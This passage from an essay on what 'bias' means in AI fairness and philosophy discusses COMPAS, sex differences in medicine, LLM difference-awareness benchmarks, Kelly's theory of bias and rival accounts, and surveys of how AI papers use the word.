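Even a full account of the causes doesn't settle whether the bank is wronging anyone, because that depends partly on what it does with the flags. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She considers a simple policy that gives everyone with a high-risk rating the same extra penalty. The average difference between groups is then the size of the penalty multiplied by the difference in their rates. If a flag adds $1,000 to the cost of a loan, reliable payers in A pay an average of $200 extra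 and those in B pay $50. But if the bank responds to a flag by offering free debt advice, the same disparity means that reliable payers in A get more help than they need, and few of them are likely to object.

### When different treatment is wanted

Women also had reason to object to COMPAS, because it treated them the same as men. ProPublica found that, among people with a high-risk score, 61.2 percent of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women. The same score therefore overstated a woman's risk relative to a man's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

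Medicine has many cases like this. The standard example in *Sex and gender differences and biases in artificial intelligence* (Cirillo, Catuara-Solarz and colleagues, 2020) is zolpidem, a sleeping drug that women clear more slowly than men, with more side effects. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration changed its dosing advice for women. Doctors also diagnose diabetes from the level of haemoglobin A1c, a blood marker, but typical levels differ by sex and ethnicity, so the same cutoff can correspond to different degrees of illness in different people. The paper also suggests that separate diagnostic criteria for males and females could help doctors recognize autism, whose symptoms differ between the sexes.

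They call such adjustments "desirable bias", while acknowledging that the word has acquired a negative connotation. They consider a bias desirable if it improves patients' wellbeing and access to care, and undesirable if it discriminates without need or good evidence. Evidence matters because an apparent difference between the sexes may come from how it is measured. More women than men are diagnosed with depression, but this may be partly because the usual questionnaires ask about symptoms that are more common in women. A model that raised every woman's estimated risk of depression would then repeat a fault in the questionnaires.

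The phrase "desirable bias" is used for different things, however. In trials of cardiovascular devices, 67 percent of patients are men, and Cirillo and colleagues propose a "desirable bias towards women" to correct this. Most people would call that removing a bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Equity in Oncology*, a review of research on AI in cancer care, cites the same idea but illustrates it with a training set for detecting melanoma that deliberately includes more men, because men get melanoma more often. By one of the definitions in *Word of the Week*, a set that matches the patient population isn't biased. It also may not be desirable for women, since it gives the model fewer examples of them to learn from. A writer who calls a bias desirable therefore still has to say what differs and who benefits.

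### Language models and "difference awareness"

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, have mostly tested for equal treatment. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 rested on the assumption that a fair model ignores differences between groups. They wanted to know whether models could also recognize when a difference matters, which they call "difference awareness".

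They wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In every benchmark, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them alike, and the possible answers are one group, the other group, or no difference. Four benchmarks test facts. One question asks which group a synagogue could limit its search for an executive director to, and the right answer under American law is Reform Jews, not Presbyterians or "religion cannot be a factor". The other four test values. One question asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota tribal member or a white American.

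The difference awareness score is the share of the 1,000 difference questions that a model answers correctly. A model could raise this score by always distinguishing between groups, so Wang and colleagues added a "contextual awareness" score. This is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, counting as incorrect those between groups it should have treated alike. A model that answers 600 difference questions correctly and wrongly picks a group in 200 equality questions scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/800 = 0.75 for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores a third on both.

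Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o were the fairest of the ten on two popular older benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely reached 0.75 on the new benchmarks. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues then gave three of the larger models extra instructions of the kind developers use to reduce bias, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might now answer that neither sex was. In effect, the models responded to a request for less bias by ignoring group differences, even when this made their answers factually wrong. The word "unbiased" can't fully explain the drop, since one of the four instructions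 instead stated that the law forbade the model to consider protected characteristics.

Scores on the value questions need more caution. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black Americans or white Americans among management analysts, and the answer in the key is Black Americans. A model that answers "neither" loses the point even if it has the employment figures right, so the score partly measures agreement with affirmative action. Wang and colleagues accept that people may hold other values and advise against averaging across the benchmarks. Many questions are also rewordings of one another. The legal benchmark, for example, contains about 15 phrasings of each of 66 scenarios.

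Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four value benchmarks. When they had a model decide whether a question called for equal or different treatment before answering it, difference awareness was higher than with any of four other methods in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

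This is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than it seems. In the first step, Llama 3 8B chose "different" for at least 98.9 percent of the questions in every benchmark, although that was right for only half of them. Most of the other models also favoured one answer, which for some was "equal". A model that answers "different" to almost everything can do well on difference awareness, as Wang and colleagues foresaw. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct decision, the final answers barely improved on two of the four benchmarks. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports accuracy separately for questions that require equality and questions that require a difference, which makes it easier to spot when a model favours one answer.

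A model can also get the right answer for a bad reason. *DART* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. Before extra training, it wrongly answered no and said that hiring should depend on qualifications. After training, it correctly answered yes, which would count as an improvement on a multiple-choice test, but the reason it gave was that Catholics have a superior moral understanding.

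### Is discrimination the opposite of fairness?

Lindloff and Siegert think much of this trouble comes from treating "unbiased" as a synonym for "fair". If fairness meant the absence of bias, and bias meant unequal treatment, a fair system would treat everybody identically. But identical treatment can be unfair, as with the single curriculum for every child in the world. They conclude that the opposite of fairness is discrimination, not bias.

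They then separate wrongful discrimination from the ordinary kind, such as telling apples from cucumbers, by asking whether the feature used is relevant. Nobody objects to a program that identifies cucumbers by colour and shape, because those features are relevant. But a program that rejects women for a job commits what they call "Capital D Discrimination", because gender is irrelevant to whether someone can do most jobs. The test gives sensible results for zolpidem, where sex affects how the body handles the drug, and for hiring a software engineer, where sex is irrelevant to the work.

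Lindloff and Siegert define the bad kind of bias as unfair treatment based on "outcome-irrelevant characteristics". This definition misses cases where a characteristic predicts the outcome but is unjust to use. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university that trains a model to predict which students will succeed. Systemic racism at the university has made students from some minorities less likely to succeed, even when everything else about them is the same. A standard model will learn this from the records and predict lower success for new applicants from those minorities. Race is relevant to the outcome because of the university's own racism, so the definition would not cover a university that rejected these applicants. It also would not cover a bank that charged everyone in group A more because membership of A predicts default.

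They could reply that they mean moral relevance, not predictive relevance. The university would then fail the test, but only because whoever applied it had already decided that using race this way was unjust. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe discrimination as harm that stems from unjust social hierarchies and stereotypes. That description covers the university but not an employer who turns people away for being born on a Tuesday. The employer clearly fails the relevance test, so they seem to need both the test and the description.

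Removing the offending characteristic from the data doesn't solve the problem either. Cirillo and colleagues cite a commercial program that predicted patients' health needs from the past cost of their care. Past cost is relevant to future cost, but it is a poor measure of need among people who have had trouble getting care, and the program discriminated significantly by race.

The university could also do some good with its predictions by using them to offer tutoring instead of refusing admission. This suggests that no test of the characteristic alone will be enough. Wang and colleagues point to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities that most benefit the least advantaged. This principle would favour the tutoring and count against the refusals. It fits the synagogue less well, since the usual case for letting it hire a Jewish director rests on religious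 freedom.

Lindloff and Siegert are right that "unbiased" and "fair" are different, but their replacement, "discriminate", is ambiguous in much the same way as "bias". As Wang and colleagues note, it can mean either to tell groups apart or to do so unjustly. Capitalizing the D distinguishes the two meanings in writing, but listeners can't hear the capital.

### Bias, stereotype and prejudice

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) keeps "bias" as a neutral word and uses other words for criticism. It defines bias as prior information, which any intelligent system needs in order to act. This meaning is close to inductive bias. The paper calls a bias "stereotyped" if it comes from aspects of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and an action "prejudiced" if it is based on a stereotyped bias.

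Their experiment shows why they wanted separate words. They used a program called GloVe, which represents each word as a list of 300 numbers calculated from the words that appear near it, in this case in about 840 billion words of web text. Words that appear near similar words get similar lists. For each flower and insect name, Caliskan and colleagues measured how much closer its list was to those of pleasant words than to those of unpleasant ones. They then divided the difference between the flower and insect averages by the standard deviation across all the names. The result was 1.50 in favour of flowers, where 0.8 already counts as large. The same comparison between typical European American and African American names gave 1.41 in favour of the European American names.

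A similar measure compared the names of 50 occupations with words for men and women. The strength of an occupation's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation. Caliskan and colleagues describe the biases they found as morally neutral for flowers, problematic for race, and "simply veridical", meaning true to the facts, for occupations. These distinctions do not follow from the calculations alone, and a reader who saw only the numbers 1.50 and 1.41 could not tell which one to worry about.

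A bias can be accurate and still be unsafe to act on. The association between women and certain occupations accurately described the American workforce in 2015. If an employer's software used it to rank women lower for engineering jobs, Caliskan and colleagues would call the result prejudiced, whether or not anyone intended it. Their definition may be too broad, since it depends on where the information came from and not on the purpose of the action. Read strictly, it could also classify as prejudiced the tutoring that the university offered on the basis of its racially skewed records.

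In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan says that developers should establish an explicit way of deciding which biases in language are acceptable, rather than try to "sanitize or eliminate" those biases.

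## Whether blame is part of the meaning of "bias"

Whether "biased" sounds like a criticism depends on the noun it describes. "The judge is biased, but there's nothing wrong with that" sounds odd, while the same sentence about a coin sounds fine. "Cruel" is different because calling a remark cruel both describes and criticizes it, so anyone who says that a remark was cruel but that there was nothing wrong with it needs to explain what they mean. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", a term that Bernard Williams made popular in 1985. If "bias" worked like "cruelty", the idea that some biases are acceptable would be hard to understand.

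The word may have two senses, or a single neutral one that takes on blame from its context, or it may always criticize, in which case people who talk about biased coins are speaking loosely. Philosophers have recently argued for versions of all these views, and three cases help to tell them apart:

- A statistician estimates a variance from five draws and divides by 6 instead of 4. This shrunken estimator averages a third below the true value but has a smaller mean squared error than the unbiased one.
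- A learner finds several rules that fit its records equally well and picks the simplest.
- A hiring model, trained on a company's mostly male past recruits, gives a woman a lower score than an equally qualified man.

### Kelly's two senses

*Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), by the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly, is the fullest recent account of bias. An excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly begins with Plato's suggestion that the truest courage is most likely to be found among philosophers. Most readers will suspect that Plato, being a philosopher, was biased, and Kelly's book is mainly about bias in this sense.

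Kelly holds that bias in this critical sense is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. A norm is genuine if people really ought to follow it, which excludes mere customs and averages. A court that convicts an innocent person departs from such a norm, but one mistake doesn't make it biased. It is biased if its mistakes follow a pattern, for instance because the judge assumes that defendants of one race are probably guilty.

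It can be hard to tell which norm applies. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a mother who can save only one of two drowning children. She suppresses her "implicit bias" towards her own daughter and saves a stranger's son, whose prospects are better. Most people would think her callous, but not a lifeguard who made the same choice. Parents are allowed to favour their children, so a mother who saved her daughter would not be departing from a genuine norm of impartiality.

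Kelly recognizes a second, non-pejorative sense of "bias" because a coin can be biased even though it has no duty to land heads half the time. In this sense, a thing is biased if it systematically departs from a standard, and the departure carries no blame. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the standard for a coin is the behaviour of a fair coin.

Kelly connects the two senses through symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike in whatever respect matters in the context. A fair coin lands on its two faces equally often, and an unbiased referee applies the rules equally to both teams. Kelly thinks typical biases break a symmetry of this kind, but he doesn't think every symmetry is worth keeping. His example is Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands halfway between two identical bales of hay and will starve unless it treats the bales differently. Treating everyone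 alike can also mean treating everyone badly. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews recalls a football player's remark that the coach Vince Lombardi treated everyone the same, like dogs. If so, Lombardi was unbiased, but the players still had grounds for complaint.

The same reviewer offers a counterexample to the main definition. Suppose a basketball referee always calls a foul on the player with the ball for running into a defender, even when the defender committed the foul by stepping sideways into the player's path. The referee makes this mistake equally often against both teams. The reviewer considers this referee incompetent but not biased, even though the calls depart systematically from the rules. Kelly also discusses an incompetent referee, but that referee makes wrong calls at random, so the example doesn't challenge the definition.

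Kelly does answer some similar cases, such as a person who always mispronounces a word or makes the same error in long division. He says that he is offering an explication, not an analysis. An analysis tries to state conditions that fit every correct use of a word and no others. An explication, an idea Kelly borrows from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, picks out the most useful notion close to the word's ordinary meaning, even though it will differ from ordinary usage "at the margins". Kelly could presumably answer the referee case in the same way.

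The reviewer thinks the mismatch is too large for this defence. Some people habitually reason that since the street is wet whenever it has rained, a wet street means it has rained. They depart systematically from the rules of logic, but few people would call them biased. Kelly can't easily classify this as bias in the neutral sense either, because people do criticize bad reasoning.

The logic example is stronger than the referee example. The referee treats the two teams alike but always sides with the defender, so a team that often drives to the basket will suffer more. A spectator could call this a bias towards the defence in ordinary English. Similarly, the bank model that overstates every applicant's risk by two points may treat all groups of borrowers alike, but it still errs against borrowers.

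Even in Kelly's critical sense, someone can be biased and still do the right thing. In an example from Public Discourse, terrorists threaten to kill a referee's family unless the referee fixes the deciding game of a championship. A referee who obeys is biased in the pejorative sense, but morality and reason both require obeying. To call someone biased in this sense is to say that they departed from a norm that matters, but something else may have mattered more.

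### Is there a neutral sense at all?

The philosopher Selim Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that "bias" has a neutral sense at all. Kelly relies on this sense in his defence against counterexamples and in his reply to the sceptic, who denies that anyone can know there is a world outside the mind. In that reply, Kelly concedes that people are biased against the sceptic's hypotheses but holds that they can still know those hypotheses are false. Berker argues that distinguishing a neutral sense from a critical one does not give Kelly what he needs in either place. The question matters for the reply to the sceptic because admitting to a bias is much more serious if the word always implies criticism.

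Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), explains what kind of thing a "non-pejorative" bias is, in Kelly's view, and disputes Berker's suggestion that all non-evaluative uses of "bias" are misuses.

The history supports Kelly on that last point. When a whole profession, such as statistics, has used a word in one way for more than a century and its members understand each other, it is hard to see what would make that use incorrect.

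A person who thinks that "bias" is essentially critical has better options than calling statisticians wrong. One is to say that the statistical term is a separate word with the same spelling and origin, much as "work" in physics is separate from "work" meaning a job. Statisticians could then keep using it, but they couldn't present it as the neutral core of the everyday meaning. Another option is to say that "biased coin" does criticize, because people toss coins to settle things fairly and a biased coin is defective for that purpose. That would explain the gambler's complaint, but it doesn't fit a stage magician who bought the coin because it was biased.

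The case for a thick concept is stronger in hiring. In *How should we understand "bias" as a thick concept in recruitment discrimination*, Seppälä (2022) responds to Cesario, a critic of experiments on bias. Cesario had argued that people who act on stereotypes in these experiments might not be making an "error" from a Bayesian perspective, which applies the rules of probability for combining prior information with new evidence. If two groups of applicants differ on average, an employer who takes this into account has not necessarily miscalculated. Seppälä answers that psychologists might still have an ethical reason to call such decisions erroneous, because they reflect illegal and morally condemnable discrimination.

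This seems right about "biased". If an employer marks down every woman because of a group average, showing that the average is true is hardly a defense against the charge of bias. It is less convincing about "erroneous", because readers will probably take that word to mean that the employer got the facts or the arithmetic wrong, which is what Cesario disputes. "Unjust" would state the objection without that confusion.

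### Accounts that leave blame out

The philosophers David Danks and Alex John London proposed the simplest neutral account in 2017, when they wrote that "bias" just refers to "deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, and the definition doesn't indicate whether anyone should meet it. Waters and Honenberger object that this covers too much. Every crime deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour, and an athlete who fails to make a team deviates from the team's standard, but nobody would call either one a case of bias. The definition also lacks Kelly's requirement that the deviation be systematic, so a single deviation would count. Its advantage is that it prompts people to ask which standard they mean.

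In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Louise Antony (2022) argues that "bias" fundamentally means a "bent or tendency", which is neither good nor bad in itself. She points out that magicians delight audiences with biased coins, but that using one to bet against people who believe it is fair betrays their trust. The coin is the same in both cases, so the wrong must lie in how the person uses it.

Antony tries to solve what she calls the "Bias Paradox". Feminist critics had argued that nobody can be perfectly impartial and that impartiality is a mistaken ideal. But if it is, it is unclear what is wrong with the partiality of men who wrote women out of history or science. Antony accepts that everyone has biases, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. She thinks people need them for much the same reason Mitchell's learners do, which is that the evidence always fits many hypotheses, a problem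 philosophers call underdetermination. Antony argues that a bias is bad when it operates in the wrong context.

Antony's account of prejudice starts from a psychological finding that people tend to assume the members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. This habit can help a child who has met one tiger form sensible expectations about the next. When people apply it to social groups, they are more likely to treat the effects of unequal circumstances as inborn. Antony concludes that the fault lies "with the environment, not the biases".

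Antony doesn't give enough support for the word "fundamentally". Dictionaries list "bent or tendency" as one of several meanings, alongside the critical ones. She may well have described the most useful concept for a theory of knowledge, but that doesn't make it the real meaning of a word that most people use to complain.

Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, develops a similar idea into a more exact theory. She defines a bias by its function, which is to reach a definite answer from evidence that leaves a question open. In her clearest example, which is from vision, a picture of a shaded circle can look like a bump or a hollow, and the light reaching the eye is consistent with a bump, a hollow or a flat page. People usually see a bump if the circle is lighter at the top, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. A sea creature whose light came mostly from below would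 presumably see a hollow. The assumption is useful on land but occasionally produces an illusion.

Johnson applies the same theory to three imaginary evaluators who reject a woman named Mary from graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. Ms. O believes in equality but finds that Mary somehow "seems" less suitable. MatGPT is a program that compares applicants with successful past students, most of them men. Only Mr. T has a sexist belief that he could report if asked. But Johnson argues that all three have the same bias, because each goes from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. She adds a Dr. R, who looks only at test scores and deliberately avoids information about gender. Johnson argues that even Dr. R may show a gender bias if women score lower because they have had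 less access to test preparation.

An advantage of the theory is that it can find a bias in a program that has no beliefs, but it is less clear that all biases work this way. Kelly argues in *In Defense of Bias* that many paradigmatic cases are not best understood as involving underdetermination. Suppose a judge has overwhelming evidence that a defendant is innocent but convicts out of hatred. The judge's bias overrode the evidence rather than settling a question the evidence left open. Johnson could reply that even overwhelming evidence never strictly rules out every alternative. But then every conclusion drawn from evidence depends on a bias, and the theory can't explain what is special about this judge. Johnson accepts something close to the first of these consequences, with the slogan "bias exists anywhere induction does", and agrees that a separate theory must explain what makes bad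 biases bad.

Waters and Honenberger define an AI bias as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard", drawing on Kelly's discussion of symmetry. Kelly calls broken symmetry typical of bias, but they make it the definition. They propose three reasons why a bias may be unacceptable. An "error bias" makes a system represent something less accurately. An "unfair inequality bias" distributes goods, or even attention, unfairly between people or groups. A "process bias" departs from a valid ideal of reasoning, such as the rules of logic or probability. None of these is automatically unacceptable, since a system with one of them may still be better than the alternatives.

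This arrangement separates description from criticism more cleanly than the others, but it depends heavily on what "contextually relevant" means. A hiring model that scores good programmers above bad ones is asymmetric, but in ordinary English nobody would call it biased for that. Waters and Honenberger sometimes write as if any asymmetry could count as bias. If they instead exclude this one because programmers of different ability are not relevantly alike, they have to decide which differences are relevant. For hiring, that is partly a moral decision, so the evaluation they removed from "bias" would be back in the definition as part of "relevant".

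### The three cases compared

| Account | Shrunken estimator | Learner that prefers simple rules | Hiring model that marks down women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Biased; critical or neutral depending on what accuracy requires | Biased in the neutral sense | Biased in the critical sense |
| No neutral sense, as Berker suspects | "Biased" is a misuse, or a separate technical term | The same | Biased |
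| Thick concept, extended from Seppälä on hiring | Needs a separate sense | Needs a separate sense | Biased, even if its predictions are accurate |
| Danks and London | Deviates from being right on average | Deviates from treating all fitting rules alike | Deviates from equal treatment |
| Antony | A harmless tendency | A necessary tendency | A tendency at work in the wrong context |
| Johnson | Biased, but so is the "unbiased" estimator | Biased; the central case | Biased; needs a further theory to explain why it is bad |
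| Waters and Honenberger | Error bias, acceptable if it lowers total error | Usually acceptable | Unfair inequality bias |

The accounts differ most on the estimator. Kelly counts accuracy as a genuine norm, so an estimator that averages a third below the truth seems to be biased in the critical sense. But accuracy might mean being right on average or being close to the truth in a typical sample, and dividing by 6 does worse on the first and better on the second. On Kelly's account, then, whether the estimator is biased in that sense depends on what the estimate is for.

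The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews would avoid the difficulty by denying that accuracy is a genuine norm of belief. People who once believed that the sun goes around the earth were wrong, but their belief fitted their evidence, and the reviewer doesn't think it was biased. By this standard, a statistician who has a good reason for dividing by 6 can't be criticized. But the standard is too lenient for the hiring model, which may fit the company's records perfectly. To criticize the model, one has to consider how the company produced those records or what the company owes applicants.

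The estimator raises a different problem for Johnson. Five draws don't determine the true variance, so an estimator that divides by 6 goes beyond the data, and so does one that divides by 4. Both therefore involve a bias in her sense, and the statistician's distinction between them is lost. This doesn't refute her theory, since Johnson also aims at an explication, but it means that the theory unifies inductive bias with prejudice and leaves out statistical bias.

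The learner is an easier case because no genuine norm requires it to treat every rule that fits the data equally. If it did, it could predict nothing about new cases. Its preference for simplicity can still produce bad results, as in Delzer and Bender's experiment, where a network judged pictures by their background instead of the red square. Antony could call this preference a useful tendency in the wrong context, and Waters and Honenberger could call it an error bias. Someone who allows only the critical sense of "bias" would have to say that the network became biased when it was given the misleading data, or that it was wrong but not biased.

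All the accounts give grounds for criticizing the hiring model, but the grounds differ, and the difference matters if the model is accurate. Suppose that women at this company really have received lower performance ratings because managers gave them the worst assignments. A model that predicts lower ratings for new female employees may then be right. Danks and London could call it unbiased by the standard of accuracy and biased by the standard of equal treatment. Kelly and Seppälä can appeal to the moral norm against discrimination whether or not the model is accurate. Antony directs attention to the managers, and the company should start with them if it wants to fix the problem. Her formula that "the problem lies with the environment" would not excuse the company for continuing to use the model, because in her own coin example, the gambler who knowingly brings a biased coin to a bet is at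 fault.

### "I meant it technically"

Suppose an engineer writes that a company's hiring model has a "simplicity bias", and a journalist asks why the company uses a biased model. The engineer replies, "I meant it technically." If "bias" can be used correctly without expressing a value judgment, this can be a good answer to a question about the word.

The engineer can't defend the model by saying that "bias" is a neutral word. If the word means only a tendency or an asymmetry, it can describe harmful tendencies as well as harmless ones, so its neutrality is not evidence that the model's tendency wrongs no one. The preference for simple rules may have led the model to rely on sex, a single fact that was easy to learn from the records, instead of a more complicated combination of skills. The defence would work better if the technical sense applied only to harmless things, but none of the neutral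 accounts limits it in that way.

The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, uses alphabetical order to show how a rule that seems too abstract to be unfair can become unfair in use. In the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically but were slow to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson also once supervised a university exam in which the last alphabetical group, about 80 students, was almost entirely Asian. These students had the same light, desks and paper as everyone else, so the same rule did not disadvantage them.

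Stinson attributes some of the bitterness in debates about AI bias to people talking past one another. In June 2020, an image circulated in which a program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a recognizable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied on Twitter that such systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. This led to a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team. LeCun was explaining where the asymmetry came from, and he may well have been right, but his remark leaves open who should have noticed the problem and what harm such a program could do. Better data also cannot always solve the problem, as Stinson points out; in the Toronto case, fixing the data would have meant giving the children new surnames.

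An engineer who uses "bias" in a technical sense may also be misunderstood because of how people process words. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, when a writer uses a word in a less common sense, inferences from its dominant sense can still affect how people interpret it. Eugen Fischer and colleagues found professional philosophers about as susceptible to this as psychology undergraduates, though the philosophers were generally better at suppressing irrelevant inferences. The finding isn't specific to "bias", and for a statistician the technical sense may be the dominant one. But readers who mostly see the word in news about courts and employers may still take "biased" as an accusation, even after reading a technical definition.

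## How AI researchers use the word in their papers

AI researchers use "bias" in different senses, which can cause confusion. The same conferences publish papers on lending decisions, search algorithms and the training of neural networks, and the word appears in all of them. Several teams have surveyed this literature, but they counted different senses of the word, so their figures are hard to compare.

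### A setting to tune or a harm to prevent

In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest search. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "bias" and found 16,464 papers. Removing duplicates and keeping only papers in English published after 2000 left 14,355, of which 6,520 also matched a list of AI terms. They then ran a topic model on the abstracts, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without any information about what the words mean. It produced 39 groups, 24 of which appeared in all three runs. After reading the most typical papers for each, they kept 18 topics and sorted them into four themes: algorithms, particular applications, data, and social and ethical bias.

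In some of these topics, bias is a setting that researchers choose. For example, in 2022 Fu and colleagues studied satisfiability problems, where the task is to determine whether true/false variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list. A program can search for an answer by starting with random values and flipping one variable at a time. In an ordinary random walk, it picks the variable purely by chance. Fu and colleagues used a biased random walk, which favours flips that look promising, and it reached better solutions faster. Vision researchers similarly use "centre bias", people's tendency to look at the middle of a picture, to improve programs that predict where people will look.

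Researchers on other topics use "bias" to mean a harm, such as discrimination by race or gender, or unjust decisions in criminal courts. Its meaning in research on brain scans falls somewhere in between. A "bias field" is a smooth distortion of the image, especially common with older MRI machines, that researchers try to remove although it has nothing to do with prejudice. In cybersecurity, "bias" can mean either a parameter to optimize or a fault in the training data, such as too few examples of rare attacks.

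The survey is good evidence of this range but not of how common each sense is. Because the search caught every sense of the word, an abstract about adjusting a network's "weights and biases" could enter the collection alongside one about racist lending. The topic model then grouped the abstracts largely by subject. For 4 of the 18 topics, the list of characteristic words contains no form of "bias". Two coders independently judged whether each of the 24 topics concerned bias, and they agreed on only 75 percent.

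Jarrahi and colleagues also tend to treat different senses of the word as different opinions about bias. They take research on tuning neural networks as a sign that people increasingly see "bias as a tunable statistical parameter rather than an undesirable issue". But engineers have tuned bias terms since Widrow's 1960 network, and doing so doesn't imply any view about discrimination. The search algorithms fall under data bias, a theme they describe as relatively attentive to social context, though a random walk through true/false variables involves no people.

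### One loan system, several biases

In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) sort the senses of "bias" by where each kind of bias arises. A bias may already exist in the world, enter while people gather and label data, or come from the learning step. They call the bias of the finished system "model bias" and conclude that the earlier biases "may or may not" influence it, sometimes for the better.

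Hellström and colleagues often use a loan system as an example. Before training, somebody has to choose which facts to record and what to predict, and these choices can introduce "specification bias". If employees label applications "approve" or "do not approve", their prejudices can introduce "annotator bias". After training, the bank may accept an approval only if the model's confidence is at least, say, 90 percent. Confidence tends to be lower for small groups because there is less data on them, so the bank may turn down an applicant from such a group even though the model predicted approval. Hellström and colleagues call this "uncertainty bias". It can occur even if the records match the population exactly and every label is right.

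A bias in the data may do no harm. A classifier trained only on pictures of snowmobiles in snow may miss one in a showroom but work well on a mountain. Annotator bias can even be helpful, for instance if bank employees are a little too generous to applicants from a group the bank used to refuse.

Sometimes reducing one bias means increasing another. Let Ω be the set of rules a learner may choose from, and suppose the bank insists on equal error rates for two groups:

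P(f(x) ≠ y | A = 0) = P(f(x) ≠ y | A = 1)

Here f(x) is a rule's output for an applicant, y is the correct answer, and A is the applicant's group. The bank can enforce this by removing every rule in Ω that fails the test. This step increases bias in one sense and reduces it in another. It leaves the learner fewer rules to choose from, which strengthens its inductive bias, and the rule it picks has less model bias in this respect.

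Hellström and colleagues add that if y records prejudiced decisions, a model that satisfies the equation is exactly as biased as the world its data came from.

Their survey is a work of classification, and they give no rule for which papers they included. They write that the vast majority of research on bias in machine learning refers to social discrimination, but they give no count. Jarrahi and colleagues put only 3 of their 18 topics under social and ethical bias. This does not necessarily contradict the survey's claim, because topics differ in size and AI ethics was one of the three most prominent.

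### Two disparities under one name

Researchers who study unfairness also use "bias" for different things. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, reviewed 415 papers, found by searching titles at four major conferences for "bias" or "fair" and then following citations. They left out inductive bias, sampling bias and several other technical senses, and divided the rest into two types. Type I bias is uneven performance across groups, as when a system recognizes men's faces more accurately than women's. Type II bias occurs when predictions depend on group, as when a bank's model approves one group more often than another. Researchers need the correct answers to measure Type I bias but not Type II.

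Li and colleagues trained a simple model on each of two artificial data sets to show that either type can occur alone:

| | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Positive predictions, group 1 | Positive predictions, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven performance only | 100% | 65% | 33% | 33% |
| Dependence only | 86% | 86% | 36% | 65% |

They found papers that propose ways to make predictions independent of an attribute such as sex, but justify the work by pointing to face recognition systems that are less accurate for some groups. This is a mismatch because predictions can be independent of group and still be less accurate for one group, as in the first row of the table, where the accuracy gap is 35 points. Other papers have the opposite mismatch. In the papers Li and colleagues list, "dataset bias" sometimes means uneven performance and sometimes means dependence.

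The confusion matters most when it affects measurement. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize blond hair, using photographs in which all the women were blond and none of the men were. On a balanced test, its accuracy for women and men was almost the same. A network that used sex as its only cue would be expected to show the same pattern, because it would be right about half the time for each. A researcher who checked only for uneven performance would therefore have missed the network's reliance on sex.

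Li and colleagues call the confusion extensive, but they don't report how many of the 415 papers contain it. They describe five kinds of confusion and cite three examples of each. Some of the mismatched introductions may reflect less confusion than they seem to, because researchers often open with a famous failure just to show that a subject matters.

Their own definition of Type II bias is ambiguous too. The verbal definition applies to a model that depends on a demographic attribute to make its predictions, but the formula requires only that the predictions differ in frequency between groups. A bank's model that considers only income and debts would meet the formula if one group had higher debts, even though it never used anyone's group. A bank accused of "Type II bias" would need to know which definition was meant.

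### Measuring bias without defining it

Ghosh and Wilson's count of 155 papers without a working definition came from a narrower search. They searched four publication venues, from 2014 onwards, for papers that mentioned AI or language models together with "bias", "harm" or "stereotype". They screened 727 abstracts and kept 189 papers, mostly about bias related to human identity.

Of the 155 papers, 61 gave only examples of bias and the other 94 gave a mathematical measure. One of the 94, by Ghate and colleagues, measures gender bias in a set of image search results as the scaled difference between the numbers of images of each gender. Many scientists would call such a formula a definition, and counting these formulas would raise the share of papers with a definition from 18 to 68 percent.

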